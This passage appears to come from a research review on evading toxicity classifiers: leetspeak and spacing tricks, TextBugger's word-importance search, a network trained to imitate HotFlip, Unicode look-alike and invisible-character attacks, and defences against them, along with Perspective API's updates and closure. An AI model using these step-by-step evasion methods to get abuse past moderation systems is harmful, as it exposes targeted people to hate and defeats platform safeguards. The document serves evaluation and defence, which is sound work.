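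Neither team properly studied readability. Gröndahl and colleagues concede that text without spaces is noticeably harder to read, but argue that readers can recover the message. Kahu and Ahuja showed samples to their classmates, who all agreed that the hateful meaning remained. It is plausible that readers would recover the meaning of a short insult, but much less so for an 84-word Wikipedia comment, which few people would bother to decipher. Some of the successes on that dataset may therefore not count as evasion.

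### How much the defences restored

Gröndahl and colleagues tried adversarial training by adding an altered copy of every training comment, with its correct label. It worked very well against leetspeak, which always replaced the same letter with the same number. The score of the CNN+GRU trained on racism and sexism fell from 0.76 to 0.09 under attack and returned to 0.77 after retraining. Random typos are harder to cover, but retraining still raised the same model's score from 0.27 to 0.67, and a spell checker raised it to 0.68. For the CNN+GRU trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims, the spell checker helped less, raising the score from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with 0.61 after retraining.

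Retraining brought the word-based models to within 0.06 to 0.10 of their original scores when the attack inserted spaces. It did not help when the attack removed spaces, and scores stayed between 0.00 and 0.02. Removing the spaces turns a training comment into one long "word", which helps the model only if someone later posts exactly the same comment.

Deleting all spaces from both the training data and incoming comments is a simple remedy for character models. Adding or removing spaces then makes no difference, and the remedy lowered F1 by at most 0.03. For word-based models, Kahu and Ahuja suggest using a dictionary to restore missing spaces, though some strings can be divided in more than one way.

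Retraining restored most of the performance lost to added words for five of the seven models. If the same harmless words also appear in hateful training comments, the model learns that they are weak evidence. In the invented sum above, changing their weights from −0.6 to −0.1 would raise the final probability from 0.31 to 0.85. The two models trained on the offensive tweets, where only about 6% of examples were hateful, benefited less. One remained 0.16 below its original score in the harder version, and the other, a word-based logistic regression, fell from 0.45 to 0.30.

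All these recoveries were against attacks the defender already knew about, since the same program altered the training and test comments. Ordinary data would not have prepared the models either. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) points out that the people who wrote the comments in such datasets had no toxicity filter to evade, and so no reason to disguise anything.

### Spacing in later models

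Newer language models split an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces instead of discarding it as unknown, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested two BERT models and Perspective's separate identity-attack score on short sentences written to have clear correct answers. Perspective recognised 98.6% of plain expressions of hatred, 80.1% of hateful sentences with a missing word boundary, and 74.0% of those with spaces between letters. The BERT models recognised only 43.9% and 37.6% of the last group.

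Large language models have done better, at least in English. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), ChatGPT was correct on 99.3% of English cases with missing word boundaries and on all of those with added spaces. Results in other languages are less consistent. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested whether models understood derogatory Bangla expressions with altered spacing. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by 26 points to 64%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 89%. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that a BERT model trained on disguised Korean text had an error rate of 35% when the disguise altered spacing and syllables, compared with 27% when it respelled words by sound.

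### Friendly sentences with a swear word

Gröndahl and colleagues suggested returning to keyword detection as one answer to added words, because a program that looks only for hateful terms can ignore "love". But another of their experiments shows why keywords are a poor guide to hate. They added a common swear word to five harmless sentences and compared Perspective's toxicity scores.

| Sentence | Original score | With a swear word |
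|---|---|---|
| "You are great" | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| "I love you" | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| "I am so tired" | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| "Oh damn!" | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| "Food is amazing" | 0.02 | 0.68 |

None of these sentences attacks anybody. Perspective's definition of toxicity includes rudeness, so one could defend a higher score for swearing in a polite forum, although 0.82 is hard to justify for a compliment. The score is much less suitable for a site that wants to remove hate speech. At a threshold of 0.7, the site would block a profane "I love you" and publish all nine hostile comments altered by the "love" attack.

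The researchers chose the five sentences by hand, but later work with ordinary comments showed the same tendency. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found profanity in 82% of the comments that Perspective scored high but participants rated as harmless. Among comments that Perspective scored low but participants rated as harmful, the largest group, at 39%, was attacks on people's identity.

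The academic detectors also often misclassified rude language as hate. Four of the five models tested labeled only 23% to 40% of the offensive but non-hateful tweets as non-hateful. The exception was the model that didn't recognize the offensive words. A score designed for hate can avoid this mistake. Perspective's identity attack score correctly labeled 98% of the non-hateful profanity in Röttger and colleagues' test as non-hateful. But it did so for only 28.4% of sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur about themselves or their friends, and 15.6% of sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

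## Automated search and hidden characters against commercial text services

Hosseini and colleagues chose their edits by hand in 2017. A year later, Gröndahl and colleagues wrote programs that altered thousands of comments without using the classifier's responses. By then, other researchers were automating the choice of edits as well, using a classifier's scores to select which words to change and which changes to keep.

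### Finding the words that drive the score

Suppose a site withholds comments that score above 0.5, and its classifier gives "Only a fool would believe this rubbish" a score of 0.84. (All the scores in this example are invented.) A search program first deletes each word in turn and asks for the score of what remains. The drop in the score measures how much the word mattered:

importance of a word = score of the full sentence − score without that word

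| Word deleted | Score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| "fool" | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| "rubbish" | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| "this" | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| "only" | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| "believe" | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| "a", "would" | 0.84 | 0.00 |

The program starts with "fool" and tries three slightly altered versions, which give the sentence scores of 0.79, 0.63 and 0.58. It keeps the last one, provided the sentence passes an automatic check on its meaning. Since 0.58 is still above the threshold, the program moves on to "rubbish". Three altered versions of that word bring the score to 0.51, 0.44 and 0.37, so it keeps the third and stops. The search takes 14 queries, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model.

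For longer texts, Li and colleagues' TextBugger program scores each sentence separately and ignores those the classifier already considers harmless. An attacker with the model's weights can skip the deletions, because a single calculation shows how sensitive the score is to every word.

If a comment contains both "fool" and "idiot", and either alone would produce a high score, deleting one barely lowers the score, so the program treats both as unimportant. It also never undoes a change, so it can miss a better combination. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no alteration would succeed.

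Kahu and Ahuja first tried to rank words by having Perspective score each one separately, but the top-scoring word was often not the one they considered most toxic. Ranking words by deletion matched their judgement much better, probably because the rest of the sentence remained as context.

### TextBugger

For each important word, TextBugger tries four kinds of small spelling change and one replacement with a word of similar meaning, then keeps whichever lowers the score most. Li and colleagues tested it on five toxicity classifiers, using Wikipedia comments averaging 55 words from Jigsaw's toxic-comment competition. They compared it with DeepWordBug, an earlier automated attack that altered 10% of the words and chose its edits at random.

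| Classifier | DeepWordBug success rate | TextBugger success rate | Words TextBugger changed | TextBugger success rate after spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% | 14.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% | 29.0% |
| ParallelDots | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Aylien Offensive Detector | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 42.7% |

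Changing 5.6% of a 55-word comment means changing about three words. An attack on Perspective took 103 seconds on average. The researchers had 12,630 toxic comments and as many harmless ones but don't state how many they sent to Perspective, so the precision of the 60.1% figure is hard to judge. They had to train the IBM and Facebook classifiers themselves, so those two results are less informative about what customers were using.

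A white-box test on three models that the researchers trained themselves shows most clearly how much it matters which words are altered. Altering 10% of the words at random changed at most 1.4% of the verdicts, while TextBugger altered about as many words and changed between 82.5% and 94.8%.

TextBugger's automated check that altered texts kept their meaning was weak. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the original and altered texts' embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which often fails to tell opposites apart. The human check is more convincing. Li and colleagues showed 500 unaltered texts and 500 successfully altered ones to 297 online workers, who correctly labeled 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. Workers noticed only 30% of the errors TextBugger introduced, compared with 38% of the errors already in the texts. However, these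 figures combine film reviews with toxic comments, so they don't show how well the toxic comments alone kept their meaning.

An attacker didn't need many queries to the target. Li and colleagues altered comments to fool their own models, then sent the altered comments to Perspective, and 23.1% to 38.1% fooled it too. This further weakens the 2017 proposal to block users after several failed attempts.

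A Microsoft spell checker reduced the attack's success rate against Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%. It repaired fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, since the substitutes were correctly spelled. Adversarial training with 2,000 altered texts worked better on the researchers' own models. Between 11.0% and 27.6% of attacks still succeeded, and the models lost little accuracy on ordinary comments. But the researchers seem to have tested the retrained models with texts altered to fool the old ones. An attacker who ran a new search against a retrained model would probably do better.

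Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version.

### Training a model to imitate a slower attack

TextBugger starts from scratch with every comment. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a neural network that applies what it learned from earlier comments to new ones.

They began with HotFlip, an existing white-box attack that changes one letter at a time. A character-based model receives each position in a text as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which letter is there, so replacing a letter means moving the 1. HotFlip calculates how steeply the model's error rises or falls with each entry in these lists, and estimates the effect of a replacement as:

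expected rise in error = slope for the new letter − slope for the old letter

If the slopes are 0.3 and −0.4, the expected rise is 0.7. One calculation estimates the rise for every letter in every position, and HotFlip follows up the most promising ones. These are only estimates, because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a letter is a large one.

Gil and colleagues trained their own toxicity classifier on the competition's Wikipedia comments and ran HotFlip against it on 13,815 toxic ones. Each attack step became a training example that paired a sentence with the position HotFlip had changed and the letter it had put there. They then trained a second network on these examples (46,000 to 64,000, depending on the version) to predict the next change directly.

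The best version of this network needed 5.05 changes per sentence to fool the researchers' classifier, compared with about 4.5 for HotFlip searches that took 19 to 39 times as long. The most thorough HotFlip search needed only 3.2 changes but took 108 times as long. Making changes at random required 56 per sentence.

The researchers then altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier passed them, and sent the results to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic". Gil and colleagues describe these as misclassified, but they include comments that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, which the researchers called "uncertain". A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have published all of the 42%, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would have caught some, so the figure is not directly comparable with TextBugger's rates.

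Five people judged 150 sentences to check whether the altered ones were still toxic. They rated 89.8% of the original toxic sentences as toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. The altered sentences came from a different version of the network than the one used against Perspective. That version made more changes per sentence, 8.6 on average, so the mismatch probably doesn't make the result look better than it is.

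### Text that looks the same but is encoded differently

Unlike TextBugger's changes, which a careful reader can spot, the changes studied in *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) are invisible to the reader.

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that almost all software uses, assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, and a separate program turns those numbers into shapes on a screen. People read the shapes, but a classifier receives the numbers, and different sequences of numbers can produce the same shapes. Boucher and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

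- Some characters have no visible shape.
- Letters from different alphabets can look alike.
- Control characters, which exist so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear alongside English, can make text display in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it.
- Other control characters, inherited from early computing, erase a neighbouring character on screen but leave it in the stored text.

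If someone replaces one letter of an insult with a letter from another alphabet that looks the same, a reader sees the same insult, but the classifier receives an unfamiliar string, as it would with a misspelling.

This kind of attack avoids the usual trade-off between fooling the classifier and keeping the message readable. Each extra misspelling makes a comment harder to read, but adding more invisible characters doesn't change how it looks. The researchers ran no test with human readers and relied on Unicode's lists of look-alikes and one widely available font. Look-alikes can differ visibly in other fonts, though rarely so much that people can't read an insult.

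Boucher and colleagues had black-box access and used a program that started with random alterations, at most five per sentence, and repeatedly combined the more successful ones. On 250 toxic Wikipedia sentences, look-alikes, reordering and deletion lowered the performance of IBM's open-source toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Perspective, tested on 50 sentences, also did worse as the number of alterations rose, but the researchers published those results only as a chart. Invisible characters had no effect on either classifier, and the researchers suspect that the tokenizer dropped them.

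Kahu and Ahuja had found otherwise. In their tests, invisible characters moved 46.9% of tweets out of Perspective's toxic range. A single invisible character was not enough, and they used far more than Boucher and colleagues allowed, which may explain the difference. Perspective may also have changed between the two studies.

Attackers were using invisible characters before *Fall of Giants* (2021) tested them against commercial text services. The paper reports that in 2018 the security company Avanan discovered that phishers had hidden these characters in malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters for Office 365.

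### Restoring the text before classification

Encoding attacks are easier to undo than misspellings. A spell checker has to guess the intended word, but software can remove an invisible character without guessing because the visible text stays the same. Software can also put the text in the order a screen would show it and apply any deletion characters before passing the result to the classifier.

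Look-alikes are harder to handle. Unicode's standard normalisation forms merge different encodings of the same letter, such as an accented letter stored as one character or as two. They don't convert a Cyrillic letter to the Latin one it resembles, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) points out, because the two are separate letters. The defender needs a table that matches each look-alike to the letter it imitates. Boucher and colleagues called writing a complete table daunting because Unicode is so large.

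They also tried a defense that needs no table. Software draws the text as a picture and reads it back with optical character recognition, so the model receives roughly what a person would see. In a test of a translation model on 500 sentences, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike characters. It also lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%, because the recognition software sometimes misread unaltered text.

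*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested such cleaning on detectors of AI-written text, which have the same weakness as moderation classifiers. Removing invisible characters restored 97% of the documents exactly. A table of just 47 character pairs restored detection of look-alike text to 86–104% of its normal level. Recovery was as low as 16% on a benchmark whose look-alike attack also replaces whole words, which a table of letters can't restore. The paper concludes that published success rates for encoding attacks mostly measure whether anyone cleaned the text first.

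I think that is right for these attacks, and it makes a high success rate against an unprotected classifier less alarming. But the 47 pairs covered look-alikes the researchers already knew about, and an attacker can search for others. Careless cleaning also damages ordinary text. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would ruin a Russian comment unless the software first checked the language, and some invisible characters have legitimate uses in Persian and in emoji.

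Defenders must also decide whether to clean the training data, the text being classified, or both. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning the training data removed altered examples that the detector could have learned from, so the final version of the detector trains on raw text and cleans text only before classifying it.

Researchers still study disguises based on a character's appearance, including for newer systems. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), for example, tests language models used as moderators on such disguises in Chinese.

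### An old experiment published in 2025

Kahu and Ahuja posted *All You Need is "Leet"* in May 2025, but they almost certainly ran the experiments in the spring of 2019, so the results probably don't show how Perspective performed in 2025. The paper mentions a 2019 Facebook conference, says that explosive devices mailed to critics of President Trump in 2018 were sent "last year", and cites a web page that the students last opened on 1 May 2019. It also describes Perspective as a convolutional network built on word embeddings, an early design that Jigsaw later replaced.

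Besides typos and missing spaces, the students tested five alterations:

| Alteration | Drop in average score | Tweets moved out of the toxic range | Same, plus tweets that got no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 23.9 points | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Look-alike letters | 33.1 points | 57.2% | 73.2% |
| Underscores instead of spaces | 40.3 points | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Invisible characters and look-alikes | 29.9 points | 49.7% | 83.6% |
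| Underscores and look-alikes | 42.4 points | 79.8% | 86.8% |

The students describe their best attack as evading detection for 86.8% of hateful text. That figure includes 7 percentage points for which Perspective returned an error instead of a result. The error was that Perspective needed more training data for the language, presumably because the foreign letters made the English text look like another language. When invisible characters and look-alikes were combined, Perspective returned this error for about a third of the tweets.

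A missing score counts as evasion if the site publishes comments that come back without one. If the site holds them for a moderator, the alteration has only drawn attention to the abuse. The more cautious figure is 79.8%, no better than the students achieved by removing only the spaces. Both percentages are shares of all the tweets, including some that Perspective had never rated as toxic, so the attack success rate as defined earlier would be somewhat higher.

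Kahu and Ahuja also entered the altered phrases from the 2017 misspelling study, found that Perspective now gave them high scores, and concluded that those attacks were futile. They give no numbers, but the result is consistent with the average of 0.72 that Gröndahl and colleagues measured for the same phrases in 2018. It overstates Perspective's progress, because the phrases had been public for two years and Jigsaw could have added them to the training data. Kahu and Ahuja's own new typos still moved 31.2% of tweets out of the toxic range.

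## How Perspective was rebuilt, updated and closed

When Kahu and Ahuja attacked Perspective around 2019, it used a convolutional network that detected short patterns of words. Jigsaw had launched the service in English and began adding languages a year later, according to VentureBeat's *Alphabet's Jigsaw expands AI-powered toxic comment detection technology to Spanish*. Each language had its own model.

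Larger models such as BERT judged comments better but cost more to run, which mattered for a service that handled 500 million requests a day by February 2021, according to Jigsaw (2021). One way to cut the cost is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large model's scores on millions of unlabeled comments. Jigsaw's Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Distillation*, trained a convolutional network this way on 28 million comments that a BERT model had scored. They measured both models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The small network matched the BERT model on ordinary comments, but on Röttger and colleagues' HateCheck sentences it scored only 0.664, compared with 0.831 for the BERT model. The widest gaps included negated insults and swapped letters, both known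 problems from 2017. Chvasta and colleagues do not say that this network ran behind the live API, but their result shows that a model can score well on ordinary comments and still do poorly on altered ones.

### A model that forms its own units

In December 2021, Jigsaw began using a different design. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model for many languages that has no dictionary. It reads bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter takes two and most emoji take four.

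The model groups these bytes with a method from *Charformer* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021). The method learns how to group the bytes while the model learns its task, whereas most language models use a tokeniser whose rules are fixed before training starts.

Suppose a comment begins with "stupid". The model gives each byte an embedding and blends it with those of its neighbours. It then cuts the text into blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and condenses each block into one embedding. Every letter therefore belongs to four blocks, one of each size. A small scoring network rates how strongly each block should count at that position, and the model turns the ratings into weights that add up to 1:

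weight of a block = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over the four blocks)

For the letter "p", with invented scores, the result looks like this:

| Block size | How the word divides | Block containing "p" | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s, t, u, p, i, d | p | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | st, up, id | up | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | stu, pid | pid | 2 | 0.53 |
| 4 | stup, id… | stup | 1 | 0.20 |

The model adds the four embeddings in these proportions, so the unit at this position is mostly "pid". It then averages the positions in pairs, which halves the length of the text, and passes the result to a Transformer, the type of network BERT uses.

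If someone replaces the "p" with a symbol, the four blocks in the table change, but "st", "id" and "stu" stay largely the same. A model with a fixed dictionary would no longer recognise the word at all. An extra letter is more disruptive because it shifts all the later block boundaries, though blending each byte with its neighbours beforehand should reduce the effect.

Although the model reads bytes, it still has to learn from examples what the surviving pieces mean. A Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one has entirely different bytes, and nothing in the design connects the two. Half of the model's initial training text came from a collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, in which it learned to fill in hidden stretches averaging 20 bytes. This probably helped, because people often misspell words in comments.

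### The test on altered spelling

Lees and colleagues tested the design on English comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset. A program gave each letter the same chance of being replaced by something that resembles it, and sometimes dropped vowels. The researchers raised that chance from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points. At 30%, about 12% of six-letter words would stay unchanged (0.7⁶).

They compared the new model with the existing Perspective model and two models that split text into word fragments, and trained none of the four specifically on altered text. All four did about equally well on unaltered comments. The new model did best at every level of alteration, but all four got worse as the alterations increased. The scores appear only in a chart.

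In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained the new model further on comments altered at the 30% setting, and its AUC returned to 0.860, the same as on unaltered text. Google's mT5, one of the fragment-based models, recovered only to 0.845, 0.021 below its own starting point.

This is decent evidence that reading bytes helps with damaged spelling, but attackers don't damage spelling at random. Lees and colleagues did not run a search like TextBugger's, which targets the words that most affect the score. They also did not test missing spaces, friendly padding or negation. A byte-level design offers no obvious protection against the last two, since padding words like "love" and negations like "not" are spelled correctly.

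AUC also does not measure how much abuse gets past a site's threshold. It depends only on how toxic and harmless comments rank against each other. If the alterations lowered every score by 0.3, the AUC would not change, but a site with a threshold of 0.7 would start publishing abuse that had scored 0.9. The program altered toxic and harmless comments alike, whereas a real attacker would alter only the toxic ones. The researchers did not measure how many altered toxic comments fell below a threshold, or whether people could still read the most heavily altered ones.

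Lees and colleagues cite the "love" attack, claim only better performance against attacks of that type, and describe the work as ongoing.

### Ten new languages, but not English

The obfuscation test used a version with 102 million parameters, smaller than the 268-million-parameter version Jigsaw launched. The launch covered Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. The older model still produced the standard English score, but developers could request a separate experimental score from the new one.

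So the new design did not cover the language in which researchers had carried out the attacks on Perspective described above. The new model also received only about 15 requests a second, or 1.3 million a day, compared with the 500 million a day that Jigsaw had reported a year earlier for the whole service.

The gains on unaltered text were also mostly outside English:

| Test set | Measure | Existing Perspective | New model, 268 million parameters |
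|---|---|---|---|
| English comments from Perspective's traffic | AUC | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Russian comments from Perspective's traffic | AUC | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Comments that mix languages | AUC | 0.716 | 0.902 |
| Tweets about women and immigrants | F1 | 0.520 | 0.551 |

The large gap for mixed-language comments overstates the improvement somewhat, because the old service did not support all of the languages in them.

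Jigsaw planned to move its other languages to the new model over time. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists the byte-level model as one "that is used in PerspectiveAPI" but does not name the languages, so anyone who tested the English score after 2022 can't tell from it which design they were testing.

### Scores without version numbers

Perspective's scores also changed without any announcement. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings, in February 2023. The dataset's creators had scored the same text with Perspective before September 2020. The number of openings scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Only 232 openings crossed 0.5 in the other direction.

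They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that uses Perspective to measure toxicity and was then less than six months old. On the benchmark's main toxicity measure, 24 models changed rank, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd although its output had not changed. Jigsaw posted some changes in an online group but told users there that it could not announce every update.

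An evasion result therefore describes the model as it was on the day of the test. Suppose a comment scored 0.84 in 2020, and in 2023 it scores 0.62 unaltered and 0.60 with a typo added. The update caused 0.22 of the drop and the typo only 0.02, but a researcher who compared the altered comment with the 2020 score would attribute the full 0.24 to the typo. Similarly, Jigsaw can appear to have fixed a weakness when it has only raised scores overall. Researchers can avoid these errors in new experiments by rescoring the original and altered comments together, but they can't correct old experiments this way because Perspective never let users call an earlier version.

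Other services handled model updates better. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES notes August 19th 2016* (2016) shows an example response from ORES, a service that rates Wikipedia edits, with a version number alongside the score. After retraining, the example edit's estimated probability of being damaging falls from 0.29 to 0.18, and the version changes from 0.1.1 to 0.1.2. Google Cloud gave customers 90 days to try a new text-recognition model (*Service announcements*, 2021). Jigsaw had good reason to keep updating its models, since insults change, but it could have labeled each version.

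### Improvement or repair of known cases

The rescored sentence openings offer some evidence of a broader improvement. Among the largest changes listed by Pozzobon and colleagues, "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and several other harmless openings with foreign names or technical terms fell almost as far. Scores for some openings with unusual compound swear words rose, one of them from 0.11 to 0.89. These openings were not published attacks, so Jigsaw had no obvious reason to fix them one by one. The newer model seems to have been better than an older one at interpreting unfamiliar words. But the list includes only the most extreme changes, and it doesn't show what Jigsaw altered.

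By 2018 Perspective had become much better at handling the misspelled phrases from the year before, but the "love" attack still worked on the same comments. Alexiou and Mertoguno tested a later version and found that it still had trouble with negated insults.

Perspective probably got better at recognizing unfamiliar spellings in general, beyond the examples that researchers had published. There is much less reason to think it became hard to evade for someone willing to search for a new edit. Testing this would require running the same search for new edits against an early version and a late one, which users could not do.

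### One tool as target and standard

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers mainly evaluated Perspective itself. In another 140, they used it to measure something else, such as incivility in online debate or the toxicity of a language model's output, or to filter training data.

The paper argues that this made some evaluations circular. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained new models on those labels and then graded the models with Perspective. For example, if Perspective scores an insult written without spaces at 0.3, the insult enters the training data as harmless, and a classifier trained on that data learns to pass it. When researchers check the classifier against Perspective, they count this mistake as correct, and they would mark a classifier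 that caught the insult as wrong.

Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on their survey of the literature and did not measure how much error the loop added. They also note that Perspective's flaws are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the volume of criticism does not prove that closed competitors are better.

### The closure and what replaces it

Jigsaw says in its closure notice that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026. It stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026 and will not offer direct migration support. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and because its mission is shifting to other challenges.

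Platforms lose a free classifier that covers 18 languages. They will have to choose a new service and set new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one model is not equivalent to 0.8 from another.

Researchers can't repeat any experiment on Perspective once it closes. To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results. Perspective gives no version number, so they recorded the time of each query instead. The archive will be useful for comparing new classifiers with Perspective on those texts. It is much less useful for studying evasion, because a stored score for an unaltered comment doesn't show how Perspective would have scored an altered version. Scoring altered comments would require the model itself, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the weights where it has the right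 to.

Jigsaw's notice mentions "various tools" inspired by Perspective without naming any. Staff at Discourse advise forum owners to move to general language models through its AI plugin. Hartmann and colleagues review several possible replacements and find drawbacks in each. Detoxify is open but covers only seven languages, and its training data reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation API is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest", which recreates the version problem.

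Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with downloadable weights that take the moderation policy as a written prompt. Hartmann and colleagues object that users rarely track prompt versions. That problem seems easier to fix than the others, because a researcher who saves the weights and the prompt together can rerun the same attack years later.

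## Context and coded language in providers' moderation endpoints

Sites that leave Perspective can send their comments to similar services from OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Microsoft. People can get abuse past these services by altering the spelling, but also by being hostile in ordinary, correctly spelled words. Readers recognise the hostility from what they know about the writer, the conversation or the group. A classifier that receives only the message may have none of that information.

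### Ordinary words with a hostile meaning

These three messages are invented.

| Message | Harmless if | Hostile if | What the classifier lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh good, another brilliant idea from Dana" | the writer admires Dana | the writer has mocked Dana all week | the writer's earlier messages |
| "People like you don't belong here" | it answers the question "What's the worst thing a neighbour ever said to you?" | it answers a newcomer's introduction | the post above it |
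| "Time to get the tourists out of the park" | a warden is about to lock the gates | the forum calls immigrant families "tourists" | the forum's private vocabulary |

A spell checker would leave all three unchanged, as would software that removes invisible characters or restores missing spaces. Such normalisation works on a misspelled insult because the insult is still in the text in altered form, but here the text is unaltered and the missing information lies outside it.

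Suppose people post the sentence about tourists 100 times, and ten of those posts are really about immigrant families. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give all 100 posts the same score. Whatever the threshold, the site either publishes the ten hostile posts or withholds the 90 harmless ones. With more training, the model could learn that about a tenth of these posts are hostile, but it still couldn't identify them.

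Other hostile messages can be recognized without outside information. A polite sentence claiming that members of some religion make dishonest employees is clearly hostile, even though it contains no slur. Researchers call this implicit hate speech, a term that also covers sarcasm and coded references to a group. A classifier that passes the sentence about employees has failed to interpret information it received.

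### What the services return

OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, lists 13 categories under harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. OpenAI reserves "hate" for hostility based on characteristics such as race, religion, disability or caste, so hostility towards chess players, for example, counts as harassment. Developers can request moderation scores for a language model's reply with the reply itself. OpenAI warns that the endpoint may flag a refusal that discusses harmful content. This is another case of the quotation problem, because the refusal mentions the harm only to reject it.

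Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes "safety attributes", each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. "Derogatory" covers harmful comments about identity, and the definition of "toxic" closely resembles Perspective's. Other attributes cover sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, so a high score on some attributes indicates only what a text is about.

Amazon Comprehend returns an overall toxicity score and seven category scores, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Customers submit a list of texts and get back one result for each text, according to AWS's *DetectToxicContent*. A site that submits a five-message quarrel as five texts therefore gets a result for each message but no result for the quarrel as a whole.

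Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Moderation* that they could not find out which model Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator used, when Microsoft updated it or how it defined hate speech in practice. They found the same gaps for Amazon and OpenAI. Google's documentation included the disclaimer "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet warns of bias involving demographic groups but does not mention sarcasm, quotation or coded terms.

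### How OpenAI chose its training examples

OpenAI launched its moderation API in 2022. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain how the company built the model behind it by training a small GPT model to score eight categories. Their labelling rules already took some account of context. Derogatory stereotypes counted as hateful, but quoting someone else's hateful statement to comment on it did not.

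The hardest part was finding examples. Only 0.017% of a sample of users' prompts contained hateful threats, so labellers would have had to read about 588,000 random prompts to find 100 of them. Markov and colleagues instead used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the texts that people label next. They drew texts from OpenAI's traffic in three ways:

- at random, to keep the sample representative
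- from texts that scored above a threshold, which were likely to be harmful
- from texts that scored closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain

Labellers marked about 40% of the texts chosen this way as harmful in some category, compared with 3.4% of random texts. For hateful content, the share rose from 0.17% to 3.09%, or from about three examples to about 62 in a batch of 2,000 texts. After three rounds of choosing and retraining, the model did better in every category than one trained on randomly selected texts.

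Active learning is good at finding borderline cases but much less useful when the model's score is wrong but far from borderline, as it can be for coded language. A coded insult that scores 0.02 is neither above the threshold nor close to 0.5, so labellers would see it only if it turned up in the random sample, and they would then have to recognise the code.

Markov and colleagues also checked which words the model relied on. They deleted pieces of each training text until the score fell below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the remaining fragments seemed unsafe on their own. The model was therefore mostly relying on relevant words, but it could often give a high score with almost none of the surrounding text.

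Some of the remaining fragments were harmless. An early version gave "black women." a high hate score. Another model sometimes classified "all immigrants." as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. To correct such associations, the researchers added 69,000 artificial examples, pairing sentences that insulted a group with the same sentences about objects such as a black blanket. The area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The researchers did not eliminate the bias, and they reported that the model handled typos poorly.

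According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the company replaced this line of models in September 2024 with one based on GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text and adds two categories for illicit advice. The new model scored 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test covering 40 languages. OpenAI calibrated its scores so that about 80% of texts scoring 0.8 should break the policy. Calibration makes thresholds easier to choose, but a perfectly calibrated model would still give all 100 posts about tourists a score of 0.1.

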